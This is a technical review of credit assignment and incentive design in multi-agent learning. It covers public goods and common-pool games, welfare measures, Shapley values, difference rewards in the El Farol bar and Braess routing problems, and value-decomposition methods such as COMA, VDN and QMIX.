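# Credit Assignment and Intervention for Group-Level Outcomes in Multi-Agent Learning Systems

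## Group-level outcomes and the problem of tracing them to individual agents

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with several learning agents in one environment. An agent here is any program that observes part of its environment, chooses an action, and adjusts how it chooses based on the results. Examples include trading bots on an exchange and language models that delegate parts of a task to one another. People who run or live alongside these systems often care less about any single agent than about group-level outcomes, which are properties of the whole population, such as the agents' total output or whether a shared resource survives. These outcomes raise two problems. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, or each of its actions, contributed to the outcome. Intervention means deliberately changing the outcome by altering rewards, rules,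 information or the agents themselves.

Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the games that concern cooperation into team games, where all agents receive the same reward, and mixed-motive games, where each has its own. In its football example, a squad that only wants to win is playing a team game. If the players are paid for each goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a striker may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If a rival manager offers far more money to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's interest directly opposes the team's.

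That last situation is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Such a group tends to get stuck in what game theorists call an equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

In a four-player public goods game, for example, each player starts with 10 units and can put any number of them into a common pot. The pot doubles and is split equally among all four players, whether or not they contributed. Each unit given becomes two, and the giver gets back a quarter of that, or 0.5. Giving a unit therefore leaves the giver 0.5 units worse off and the group as a whole 1 unit better off. Each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the other three do, so in the only equilibrium nobody gives and everyone ends with 10. If all four gave everything, each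 would end with 20.

### Measuring how a group is doing

With one agent, the reward it collects is an obvious yardstick. With many agents and mixed motives no single number is adequate, according to Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their test case is a game in which agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back only near other apples: at each step an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowth with more than four apples close by, a 1% chance with one or two, and none at all if the neighbourhood is bare. Agents that strip an area lose it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can also fire a beam that takes any agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either party. Perolat and colleagues track four measures:

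- **Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of steps. (Their prose describes an average over players. With a fixed number of players and steps, both versions rank outcomes identically.)
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N the number of agents. It equals 1 when all receive the same and falls to 1/N when one agent takes everything.
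- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A late average means that the apples lasted.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, that is, not in time-out, per step.

The four measures did not move together during training. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach, mostly because the agents were still clumsy. As they got better at harvesting, they began emptying the map about halfway through the episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From around episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability climbed again, and both ended slightly above where they had started. The recovery came mainly from the agents learning to knock each other out with the beam, rather than from restraint. Fewer of them were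 harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to regrow. Peace, meanwhile, fell steadily. In a comparison run without the beam, sustainability finished considerably lower.

This population seems to have solved its problem if we look only at the efficiency curve, but not if we look only at the peace curve. Inequality also rose on maps with walled regions that each had a single entrance, where the first agent to learn to keep others out could hold most of the reward for a long time.

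The public goods game has the same trouble in a form simple enough to check by hand. Let each player give either all 10 units or none:

| Players who give | Total payoff | Lowest payoff | Equality | Geometric mean of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.85 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 0.83 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 70 | 15 | 0.89 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

Going from no givers to one raises the total payoff by a quarter but halves the lowest payoff, the measure philosophers associate with John Rawls. Equality drops, and the geometric mean, the basis of what economists call Nash welfare, rises a little. Whether one volunteer improves the group therefore depends on the measure. Equality is the riskiest one to use alone, since it cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom row. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026)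 reports the same V shape for pairs of language-model agents. Equality was high when both defected and did badly, fell when one exploited the other, and returned towards its maximum when both cooperated.

Several recent papers therefore report more than one measure. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives the total return, the lowest agent's return and Nash welfare, each computed from returns averaged over many episodes. This averaging distinguishes agents that take turns at a costly job from agents whose roles never change. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds the total labour that agents put into a public good and how evenly they share it, which exposes free riders that a payoff total would hide. Uneven outcomes can arise even in teams with a common goal. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained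 pursuers to catch an evader and found that a shared reward was necessary for sophisticated coordination, but that the resulting strategies could leave one pursuer making most of the captures.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of measure does not often change which outcome counts as best. It scored 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, written as two-player games, by the sum of payoffs, the lower payoff and a Nash product of both players' gains. All three measures picked the same best outcome in 90% of scenarios. The exceptions were all versions of Chicken, the game of two drivers heading for each other, where the sum often ties "both swerve" with "one swerves" and the other two measures favour "both swerve" alone. The measures in the table above also agree that four givers is best, though on equality it only ties for best. But they disagree about the rows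 in between, which matters because most interventions move a group from one imperfect state to another.

Another choice, which is easier to overlook, is whose payoffs to include in the total. Cobben and colleagues count only the two players. In their scenario of two defence ministers negotiating over autonomous weapons, civilians matter only to the extent that a minister's payoff reflects them. Similarly, sellers who jointly keep prices high are cooperating, and if the population consists only of sellers, every measure of total payoff improves. The taxonomy of risks from interacting AI agents in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) lists collusion as a separate failure from miscoordination and conflict, and defines it as undesirable cooperation. Calling the sellers' cooperation undesirable makes sense only if the buyers' payoffs count too.

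### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

Once the measure of the group outcome is settled, the next question is how much each agent contributed to it. The direct approach is to compare the actual outcome with a counterfactual one, in which the agent was absent or acted differently. An agent's marginal contribution is the group outcome with the agent minus the outcome without it. This works in the public goods game, where a player who gives 10 units raises the total payoff by 10 regardless of what the others do. When four players give, their marginal contributions of 10 each sum to 40, which equals the difference in total payoff between the best and worst rows of the table.

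It works because the contributions add up, but it can fail when they interact. Suppose a group wins a prize of 100 if at least three members contribute, and nothing otherwise, ignoring any cost of contributing. If five members contribute, the group would still win without any one of them, so each has a marginal contribution of 0 even though together they produced 100. If exactly three contribute, the group would lose the prize without any one of them, so each has a marginal contribution of 100, and the three figures sum to 300, three times the prize. If only two contribute, each marginal contribution is 0 again, because the group fails with or without any one of them.

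Lloyd Shapley, the American mathematician and economist, had a way around the adding-up problem. The Shapley value is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the group could assemble. In the notation of Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value to player i is

φᵢ = E[ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ],

where v(S) is what a set of players S can secure on its own, Pᵢ is the set of players who come before i in a random order, and E is the average over all orders. Line up the five contributors at random and let them join one at a time. The two at the front add nothing. The one in third place secures the prize and adds 100, and those who follow add nothing. Each of the five is equally likely to stand third, so each has a Shapley value of 100 / 5 = 20. With exactly three contributors each gets 33.3.

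Shapley proved that this is the only rule with three properties. Players in identical positions get identical amounts (symmetry), the amounts add up to what the group achieves (efficiency, in a different sense from the apple game's), and the value of two separate games taken together is the sum of their values (additivity). One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people own a right glove each and a third owns a left glove. Either right-glove owner could leave without reducing the total, so each has a marginal contribution of 0, and under pure competition the price of a right glove would also be zero. The Shapley value gives each of them one sixth of a dollar and the owner of the left glove two thirds. The right-glove owners get something because the left glove is worthless without at least one of them.

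Marginal contribution and the Shapley value suit different purposes. Marginal contribution is the true effect of one agent changing its behaviour while the rest keep theirs the same. An agent needs this information to improve, and engineers have used it to build training rewards called difference rewards. It goes wrong when several agents act on it at once. If five contributors each learn that they are dispensable, they may all stop, and the group would then lose the prize of 100. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a payment or a loss, but the figure of 20 does not predict the loss from removing any number of contributors. The group would lose nothing if one of the five were removed and the whole prize if three were.

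*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that, for teams that act over many steps, the Shapley value is again the only rule for dividing blame that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the condition that an agent's share never shrinks when its contributions grow. It also shows that the Shapley value violates performance monotonicity, roughly the requirement that an agent should not receive more blame for acting better. This makes the rule awkward to use with agents that adapt to it.

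### Why the counterfactual is hard to get

In the threshold example, every counterfactual follows from the rules, but in a learning system someone has to estimate them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that even leaving out one agent at a time takes one extra evaluation per agent, which already calls for approximations in systems with dozens of agents. An exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every possible subgroup, which means 32 outcomes for five agents and over a million for twenty.

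Noise also makes it hard to trace a team's outcome to individual agents. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward, whether their own actions were useful, redundant or had no effect. Du and colleagues point out that agents struggle to tell a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment, and that some agents may coast, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) shows the size of the difficulty in a simulated wildfire, where any moment can be rerun with a different action and the same random events. Eight firefighting agents each choose among 20 actions at every step, which makes 25.6 billion joint choices. Moghaddasi trained four neural networks to predict the team's return. They accounted for about 90% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions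 was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Replay also had limits, because even after Moghaddasi ran each action 256 times for one of the networks, the results were too noisy to rank an agent's actions from best to worst.

Delayed rewards make it harder to trace an outcome to individual agents. In Agent Swarm, a system built around the language model Kimi K2.5, a run can reach 1,500 coordinated steps and tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) argues that spreading a single final reward over all the decisions in such a run leaves a weak and fragile signal for each one. Uniform credit also rewards a pivotal message no more than routine chatter.

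Redundancy creates the same problem as the threshold, and it is common in practice. When two of Moghaddasi's agents treat the same patch of ground in the same way, each earns zero because either treatment would have been enough. Tasks that need several agents at once create the opposite problem, as with the two contributors who are one short of the prize. For these tasks, Moghaddasi describes an earlier remedy that adds imagined copies of the agent, instead of removing it, and checks whether the outcome improves. Adding one imagined copy brings the two contributors to three and reveals the 100 that removal could not.

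Finally, all the agents learn at the same time. Each agent's environment changes as the others revise their policies, so estimates of credit become outdated. Simultaneous learning also makes the counterfactual ambiguous. Removing an agent may greatly reduce the group's performance if the other agents' policies are frozen, but the others may compensate if they can retrain. The problem was more severe in the apple game, where all the agents became better at harvesting and, for several hundred episodes, all earned less as a result.

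### Designer, planner, member

How one can fix a bad group outcome depends on how much control one has over the agents. A designer builds all the agents and can set their rewards at will. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, take the designer's position and ask which private rewards would lead the agents to raise "world utility", an externally imposed function that rates the behaviour of the whole system. They contrast the designer with an antitrust regulator, who has to add incentives to the motives people already have. The designer can shape the agents' entire "psychology", and so does not need auctions and similar devices for getting honest answers out of self-interested parties.

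The regulator is an example of a planner, an agent or institution that sets taxes, rewards or rules for others it does not own. A member is one agent in the group and controls only its own policy.

In the public goods game, a designer, a planner and a member can intervene in different ways. A designer can make every agent's reward equal to the group's total payoff. A player then gains 1 for each unit given instead of losing 0.5, which removes the dilemma. A planner cannot set rewards this way, but can pay a subsidy of 0.6 for each unit given, which turns the net loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.1. If all four players give everything, the subsidy costs 24. A flat tax of 6 per player covers this without affecting the incentive, because players owe the same tax whether or not they give. The planner must be able to see how much each player gave. A member who gives 10 units loses 5 and provides 5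 to each of the others, without changing their incentives. The member can try giving only as long as the others do, but this requires repeated play and others who notice.

Perolat and colleagues point out that even an especially clever agent that saw the trap in the apple game could not change the outcome by holding back alone. Late in training, firing the beam earned an agent more reward than not firing it, however many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire, although the average return was highest when seven agents refrained. An agent with a special power can do better for itself without solving the group's problem. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while the others generally exhausted the rest of the map.

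Most teams of AI agents in use today have a single owner, so that owner is in or near the designer's position. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, describes a shift towards systems in which many parties deploy agents on the same digital infrastructure, where nobody can rewrite everyone's rewards. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders announced the call in June 2026, with up to $10 million available (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The call covers both tools that trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation, and rules that promote cooperation or prevent collusion among agents with different owners. Tracing a failure also bears on who is legally responsible for the harm.

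## Paying each agent for its own effect on the group in the bar problem

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it is not too full. People decide separately whether to go, judging from past attendance. A prediction that most of them share will be wrong, because they go if they expect a quiet night and stay home if they expect a crowd. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) uses a larger version of the puzzle to test how a designer should reward learning agents. The intended applications include data networks and satellite constellations, where central control is difficult.

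In this version of the bar problem, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6), which peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, falls to 0.44 with 24, and is practically zero with 132. The group outcome, called the world reward, is the sum over the seven nights. Six visitors on every night would account for only 42 agents, a quarter of the population, and every agent has to go on some night. The best arrangement therefore overcrowds one night. Six agents go on each of the other six nights and the remaining 132 go on the seventh, for a total of 13.24. An even spread of 24 a night is worth only 3.08.

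Each agent is a simple learner that keeps an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After every week, it moves the estimate for the night it attended towards the reward it received. It picks nights at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and its choices become less random over time. No agent has access to the reward formula or the other agents' choices, so it can learn only from its own reward.

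### Three rewards for the same agents

Wolpert and colleagues kept the learning settings fixed and compared three rewards:

- **Equal share.** The visitors split their night's value equally, so each gets exp(−y/6).
- **Team reward.** Every agent gets the world reward for all seven nights.
- **Difference reward.** Each agent gets the world reward minus what it would have been had that agent stayed at home. The other six nights cancel out, which leaves y·exp(−y/6) − (y−1)·exp(−(y−1)/6) for the night it attended. The original name was "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man is shown his town as it would have been without him.

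The equal shares add up to the world reward, so any change that leaves every agent better off also raises the total. But each learning agent adjusts its own pick to raise its own share, and a pick that helps it can reduce the others' shares by more than it gains, which lowers the total.

Wolpert and colleagues therefore ask for a different property. A reward is *factored* if, whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs the same, its own reward goes up exactly when the group outcome goes up. The team reward is factored by definition, and the difference reward is too. The equal share is not, as one can check by starting from the best arrangement and letting one of the 132 agents on the crowded night move to a night with six visitors:

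| Reward | If it stays | If it moves | World reward in week 2,000 | Weeks to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.00 | 0.31 | 3.25 | gets worse over time |
| Team reward | 13.24 | 13.22 | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Difference reward | 0.00 | −0.03 | 13.05 | under 220 |

With an equal share, the newcomer gets 0.31 instead of nothing. Its arrival also cuts the share of each of the six agents already there from 0.37 to 0.31, but its own reward does not include this combined loss of 0.34. Other agents have the same reason to move, so the good arrangement is lost and agents keep moving until all the nights are equally full. At 24 visitors a night, each agent gets 0.018, and no agent can do better by switching, because a 25th visitor would get even less.

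The difference reward subtracts the 0.34 loss that the newcomer causes, so moving is worth 0.31 − 0.34, or about −0.03, and the agent stays where it is. The same reward also draws agents away from an even spread, because each extra visitor to a badly overcrowded night does less damage than the one before. With 24 agents on every night, one agent moving to another night raises the total by 0.006, and the reward for joining that night grows as it fills. The agents therefore end up sacrificing one night to overcrowding without planning to.

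The team reward has the same incentives, since the move lowers it by the same 0.03, but an agent has to notice that change in a number around 13 that also depends on what 167 others did that week. Wolpert and colleagues measure how *learnable* a reward is by dividing its sensitivity to the agent's own state by its sensitivity to the other agents' states. They put the difference reward's advantage over the team reward at about 11 to 1. The formula in the companion survey by Wolpert and Tumer gives about 23 to 1 for 168 agents and an ideal crowd of six, and 11 to 1 for half as many agents and an ideal crowd of three.

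The results in the table fit this account. The world rewards come from a typical run at week 2,000, long before the agents with the team reward reached the optimum. Those agents took more than 30 times as long to reach it as the agents with the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues also ran a version in which only one night had any value. Agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the difference reward. With an equal share, it was in every agent's interest to crowd into the same night. When they varied the number of agents in this version, the team reward did well in small groups and worse as the groups grew, while group size had little effect on how well the difference reward did.

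The best arrangement is best only by total value, the measure the designers chose. If the bar-goers were people who each enjoyed an equal share of their night, 36 of them would have a good evening every week and 132 would have a worthless one. Equality would be 0.21, against 1 for the even spread. A factored reward doesn't prevent this, because it stops an agent from gaining by lowering the total but doesn't limit how much one agent's gain may harm another.

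### Why nobody has to rerun the week

A difference reward needs a counterfactual, which usually takes a lot of computation. Wolpert and colleagues avoid most of that computation with a step they call clamping. They take the record of all the agents' choices, replace one agent's choice with a null choice (no night at all), and compute the world reward from the edited record. They do not work out how the other agents would have behaved without that agent, so the edited record may describe a history that could never have happened.

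This does not affect the incentives, because the subtracted term depends only on what the others did and stays the same whichever night the agent picks. Any change in the agent's reward therefore comes from the first term, which is the world reward. The argument works for any subtracted term that does not depend on the agent's own action. *COSAC* (2026) applies it to teams whose members act one after another, with a baseline that depends only on the members who acted earlier.

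The choice of baseline still affects how fast agents learn. In a simulation in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats. A baseline in which the agent chose every format outperformed one in which it chose none by more than a factor of 100. Under some approximations, the baseline that is easiest to learn from is the average group outcome over the agent's own possible actions. Because this average is often hard to compute, there is a case for fixing the action to something convenient instead.

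This argument assumes that an agent's action doesn't change what others do later. If it does, the record of the others' actions includes part of the agent's influence, and clamping the agent's action alone doesn't remove it. The designer then has to clamp everything the agent affected, which Wolpert and colleagues call its effect set. In the bar problem, they treated each agent's effect set as its own picks and ignored its small influence on what others learned, and this approximation was good enough.

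Wolpert and Tumer built a second test in which clamping only the leader's own choice can teach it the wrong night. Each leader had two followers who always attended the same night as the leader, whatever they had picked themselves. The leader's reward is the actual score minus the score recalculated with some choices clamped, or fixed, to night 0. Suppose a trio scores 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1. Clamping all three to night 0 gives the leader a reward of 1 − 0 = 1 for picking night 1. Clamping only the leader leaves the followers on night 1, which can never happen, but the scoring formula still assigns it a number. If that number is 2, the leader's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0, so it learns to pick night 0.

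With scores chosen to exploit this weakness, leaders whose effect sets left out their followers drove the world reward to its minimum, and leaders with randomly guessed effect sets did little better. The fix was to track which agents' attendance was correlated and, after 500 weeks, add each agent's two closest matches to its effect set. The group then quickly reached the optimum. The links between agents were easy to detect in this test because followers copied their leaders exactly. Correlations would be a much less reliable guide in a system where agents influence each other weakly or with a delay.

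### Routing around Braess' paradox

The bar is a toy problem. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) tests the idea on simulated data networks, which are closer to engineering, and *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives a fuller account. Routers commonly send each packet along the path that is best for that packet. Braess' paradox is the finding that, when every router does this, adding a link to a network can make every journey slower.

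In the illustration, six drivers travel between two towns. Each of the two routes has a narrow stretch that costs 10x when x drivers use it and a wide stretch that costs 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new shortcut costing 10 + x then connects the two narrow stretches. It would reduce the cost for a single driver on empty roads from 61 to 31. With six drivers, however, traffic settles at two on each of the three paths, so each narrow stretch carries four drivers and each driver's total cost rises to 92.

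The first driver to try the shortcut reduces their own travel time from 83 to 81. This adds a car to the narrow stretch used by three drivers on the other route, whose travel times each rise by 10, while the two drivers still on the old route each save 1. The first driver gains 2 and the others lose a total of 28. A difference reward would count the full net loss of 26, so the driver would not take the shortcut.

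In the experiments, an agent at each router learned from past traffic which link gave the best difference reward. The agents were compared with an idealised shortest-path method that used the current load on every router. At the highest load in the six-driver network, now carrying packets, the new link raised the cost per packet from 72.00 to 87.37 under the shortest-path method and from 72.25 to 73.41 under the agents. In a larger network with many more routing choices, new links raised the shortest-path cost from 165.4 to 197.7 at one load, while the agents' cost stayed almost level, at 166.0 before and 165.6 after. Across all the networks, Wolpert and Tumer report shortest-path costs up to 32% higher than the agents', although one of their results, 8.35 against 5.93, implies 41%.

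Wolpert and Tumer present the agents as handicapped because they had to estimate costs that the shortest-path method could read directly, but the agents also had help. Their learning algorithm was crude, so to imitate a better one, Wolpert and Tumer let a version with full knowledge of the network make about half of the routing decisions. Without this help, the agents did about as well as the shortest-path method in the six-driver network and worse in the larger one. The experiments are good evidence that the difference reward is the right reward for a router to maximize, but weaker evidence that routers can learn to maximize it with only local information.

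### The same idea as a payment

Economists had already used the same subtraction in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which gets people to report honestly how much they value something. Suppose two people value a painting at 10 and 7 and bid those amounts. The higher bidder wins and pays 7, the value the other bidder would have received if the winner had been absent. The winner's net gain of 3 equals the winner's marginal contribution, because the painting yields a value of 10 with the winner present and 7 without. Honest bidding is the best policy because the payment does not depend on the winner's own bid. According to Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, the difference reward that removes an agent entirely is essentially a Groves mechanism.

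The auction and clamping use different counterfactuals. The auction's counterfactual is the best use of the painting without the winner, whereas clamping leaves everyone else's actions unchanged.

A tax on side effects is closer still. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) defines a player's externality as the difference between how much a small change in its behaviour adds to the social cost and how much it adds to the player's own cost. Once players pay this amount, a small change in a player's behaviour changes its own total cost by as much as it changes the social cost. In the bar problem, combining an equal share of 0.31 with a charge of 0.34 gives the difference reward. On the roads, a charge of 28 for the first use of the shortcut would have the same effect. Wolpert and Tumer describe road tolls as a special case of their approach, in which the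 designer adds to an agent's existing goal instead of replacing it.

The right charge depends on what everyone else is doing, which keeps changing while they learn. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) deals with this by updating the charges more slowly than the agents update their behaviour. If the process converges, the final charges make the equilibrium socially optimal, and the paper gives conditions for convergence. Whoever sets the charges must still know enough about the game to calculate the side effects, and the paper leaves estimating them from behaviour alone to future work.

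The total paid out also matters more when the reward is real money. In the best bar arrangement, the 36 agents on the quiet nights each receive a difference reward of 0.034 and the others receive about zero. The rewards add up to 1.2, although the group produces 13.24. This is harmless for simulated agents, because their reward is a number in a program, but a firm that paid its staff this way would give them less than a tenth of what they produced. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) notes that, among the rules it studies, only the equal share always pays out exactly what the group produces.

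### What the designer needs, and where agents get stuck

In both the bar and the routing experiments, a single designer controls every agent's reward. If the routers belonged to different companies, a planner would have to impose tolls instead.

The designer also has to know the group function well enough to evaluate it with one agent missing. This is easy in the bar problem because the value of each night depends only on that night's attendance. An agent can calculate its difference reward from the head count on the night it went, whereas the team reward requires figures for all seven nights. Most tasks cannot be separated this way. *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) still uses difference rewards to train agents that divide tasks among themselves. During training, a central program evaluates the team's objective with and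 without each agent. After training, the agents act on local information. Training methods for deep neural networks and for teams of language models also use this subtraction.

Even with perfect knowledge and complete control, agents can settle on a poor arrangement. Wolpert and Tumer note that the equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of the group outcome, so no single agent can improve on them, though two agents moving together might. Suppose two guards watch sites whose values count only once, however many guards are there. The first can watch a gate worth 11 or a bridge worth 10, and the second can watch the gate or a tower worth 1. If the first is at the gate and the second at the tower, the total is 12. The first would lose by moving to the bridge, because 10 is less than 11. The second would add nothing at the gate, which already has a guard, and would give up the 1 from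 the tower. The best arrangement has the first guard at the bridge and the second at the gate, for a total of 21, but neither guard has a reason to move first.

The equal share, which did very badly in the bar problem, solves this case. The second guard would move to the gate to receive 5.5, half of the gate's value, and the first would then leave for the bridge. Sharing a site's value rewards agents for going where they are not needed. That is disastrous when crowding destroys value, but here it happens to get a misplaced guard to move.

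Paccagnan and Marden calculated how bad such equilibria can be. Their formula shows that marginal-contribution rewards guarantee only half of the best possible total in coverage tasks like this one. The equal share guarantees slightly more than half, and the best reward of the type they consider guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the team reward and the marginal-contribution reward have the same worst-case guarantee. The guarantees match because the two rewards give agents identical incentives. The difference reward gets agents to an equilibrium faster but does not help them choose a better one.

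These guarantees describe the worst equilibrium, which learning agents may rarely reach. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the equilibria behind the standard worst-case bounds are unstable in congestion games, where an agent's loss from using a road or other resource depends on how many agents use it. Learners starting almost anywhere else move away from these equilibria. The guards, however, each strictly lose by moving alone, and learners tend to stay at an equilibrium of that kind, even a bad one.

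Learners may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues show that in large routing games, agents that react strongly to the delays they experience can keep oscillating, with an average delay of up to 2^p times the optimum, where p is the degree of the delay function. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, the factor is 16. This can happen with just two identical roads, if all the drivers keep switching together from one to the other.

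## Credit assignment in trained teams and the shared-key task

In the bar problem, a designer can calculate a difference reward exactly because a formula gives the value of every night. Most tasks have no such formula, and many cannot be replayed either. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, nobody can rerun one moment of a battle with a single soldier doing something else. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies and predict rewards, offers a way to learn the counterfactual from experience.

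Most of the methods below train the agents together but let them act separately. During training, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the full state of the environment. After training, each agent has only its own observations. All agents receive the same team reward throughout.

### A learned counterfactual

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA. It trains one central network, the critic, to predict the team's future reward Q(s, a) from the state s and the joint action a of all agents. Agent i's credit for its action is

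Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to action a′, and the sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions. The subtracted sum is the baseline, the team reward the critic expects on average if the others do what they did and agent i follows its usual policy.

Suppose a soldier can attack or retreat. Given what its teammates are doing, the critic predicts a team reward of 10 if it attacks and 4 if it retreats. The soldier currently attacks 75% of the time, so the baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. The credit is 1.5 for attacking and −4.5 for retreating, so training makes the soldier attack more often. Once it attacks 99% of the time, the baseline is 9.94 and the credit for attacking is only 0.06, so the updates shrink as the policy settles.

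A difference reward needs a default action for comparison, and Foerster and colleagues point out that the right choice is often unclear. Averaging over the agent's own actions avoids this choice. The average was often too hard to compute in Wolpert and Tumer's work, but COMA computes it easily because its critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one prediction for each action the agent could take. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. Like the term subtracted in a difference reward, the average does not depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning.

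Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles with three to five units a side, where each unit had its own agent and could see only as far as it could shoot. The most informative comparison is with a version that kept the central critic but replaced the counterfactual baseline with the average value of the state. COMA won 4 to 10 percentage points more often than this version in all four battles. With five marines, for example, it won 81% of its games against 71%. But in the hardest battle COMA averaged 47%, and a simple script that ran forward and concentrated fire won 63%.

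*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this idea, but computes a separate baseline for each objective, so an agent's credit is a list of numbers, one per objective. This is useful when no single measure captures a group's performance.

COMA's weak point is the critic. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that the baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in each state. A critic can also predict the team's total accurately and still assign credit badly. If the total is around 100 and one agent's choice changes it by 1, a critic that is off by 2 is close on the total, but the credit it assigns is mostly error. Moghaddasi's wildfire networks had this kind of problem.

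### Splitting the team's value into parts

Another approach skips the counterfactual. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed a method known as VDN, which assumes that the team's value is a sum:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Each Qᵢ depends only on agent i's own observations and actions, and training adjusts all of them until their sum matches the team's reward. Each agent then picks the action that maximises its own Qᵢ, which also maximises the sum. Sunehag and colleagues intended this decomposition partly as a remedy for lazy agents.

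Agent i can use Qᵢ to compare its own actions, but Qᵢ does not measure how much the agent contributes to the team. Adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of another's leaves every total unchanged, so the team's reward cannot determine which version is right.

A sum also cannot represent teamwork in which one agent's action makes another's more valuable. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe game, which gives the team a reward of 7 whatever the agents do next, and a joint game. In the joint game, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Switching from A to B therefore adds 1 to the reward if the partner chooses A and 7 if the partner chooses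 B. A sum has to use one figure for both cases, and the best compromise is 4. The sum then values both agents choosing B at 6.5, which is less than 7, so a team trained with VDN chooses the safe game and gets 7 instead of 8.

Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, gets the 8. It replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the agents' values in any way that satisfies

∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

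Raising one agent's value must never lower the total. This monotonicity condition is weaker than requiring the total to equal the sum of the agents' values, but it still guarantees that the agents' separate best choices together form the team's best choice. QMIX enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. A separate network sets those weights from the full state.

The condition fails when an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at that moment. This happens in the bar problem, where a night is worth choosing only if few others choose it, and in any task where two agents should avoid doing the same job.

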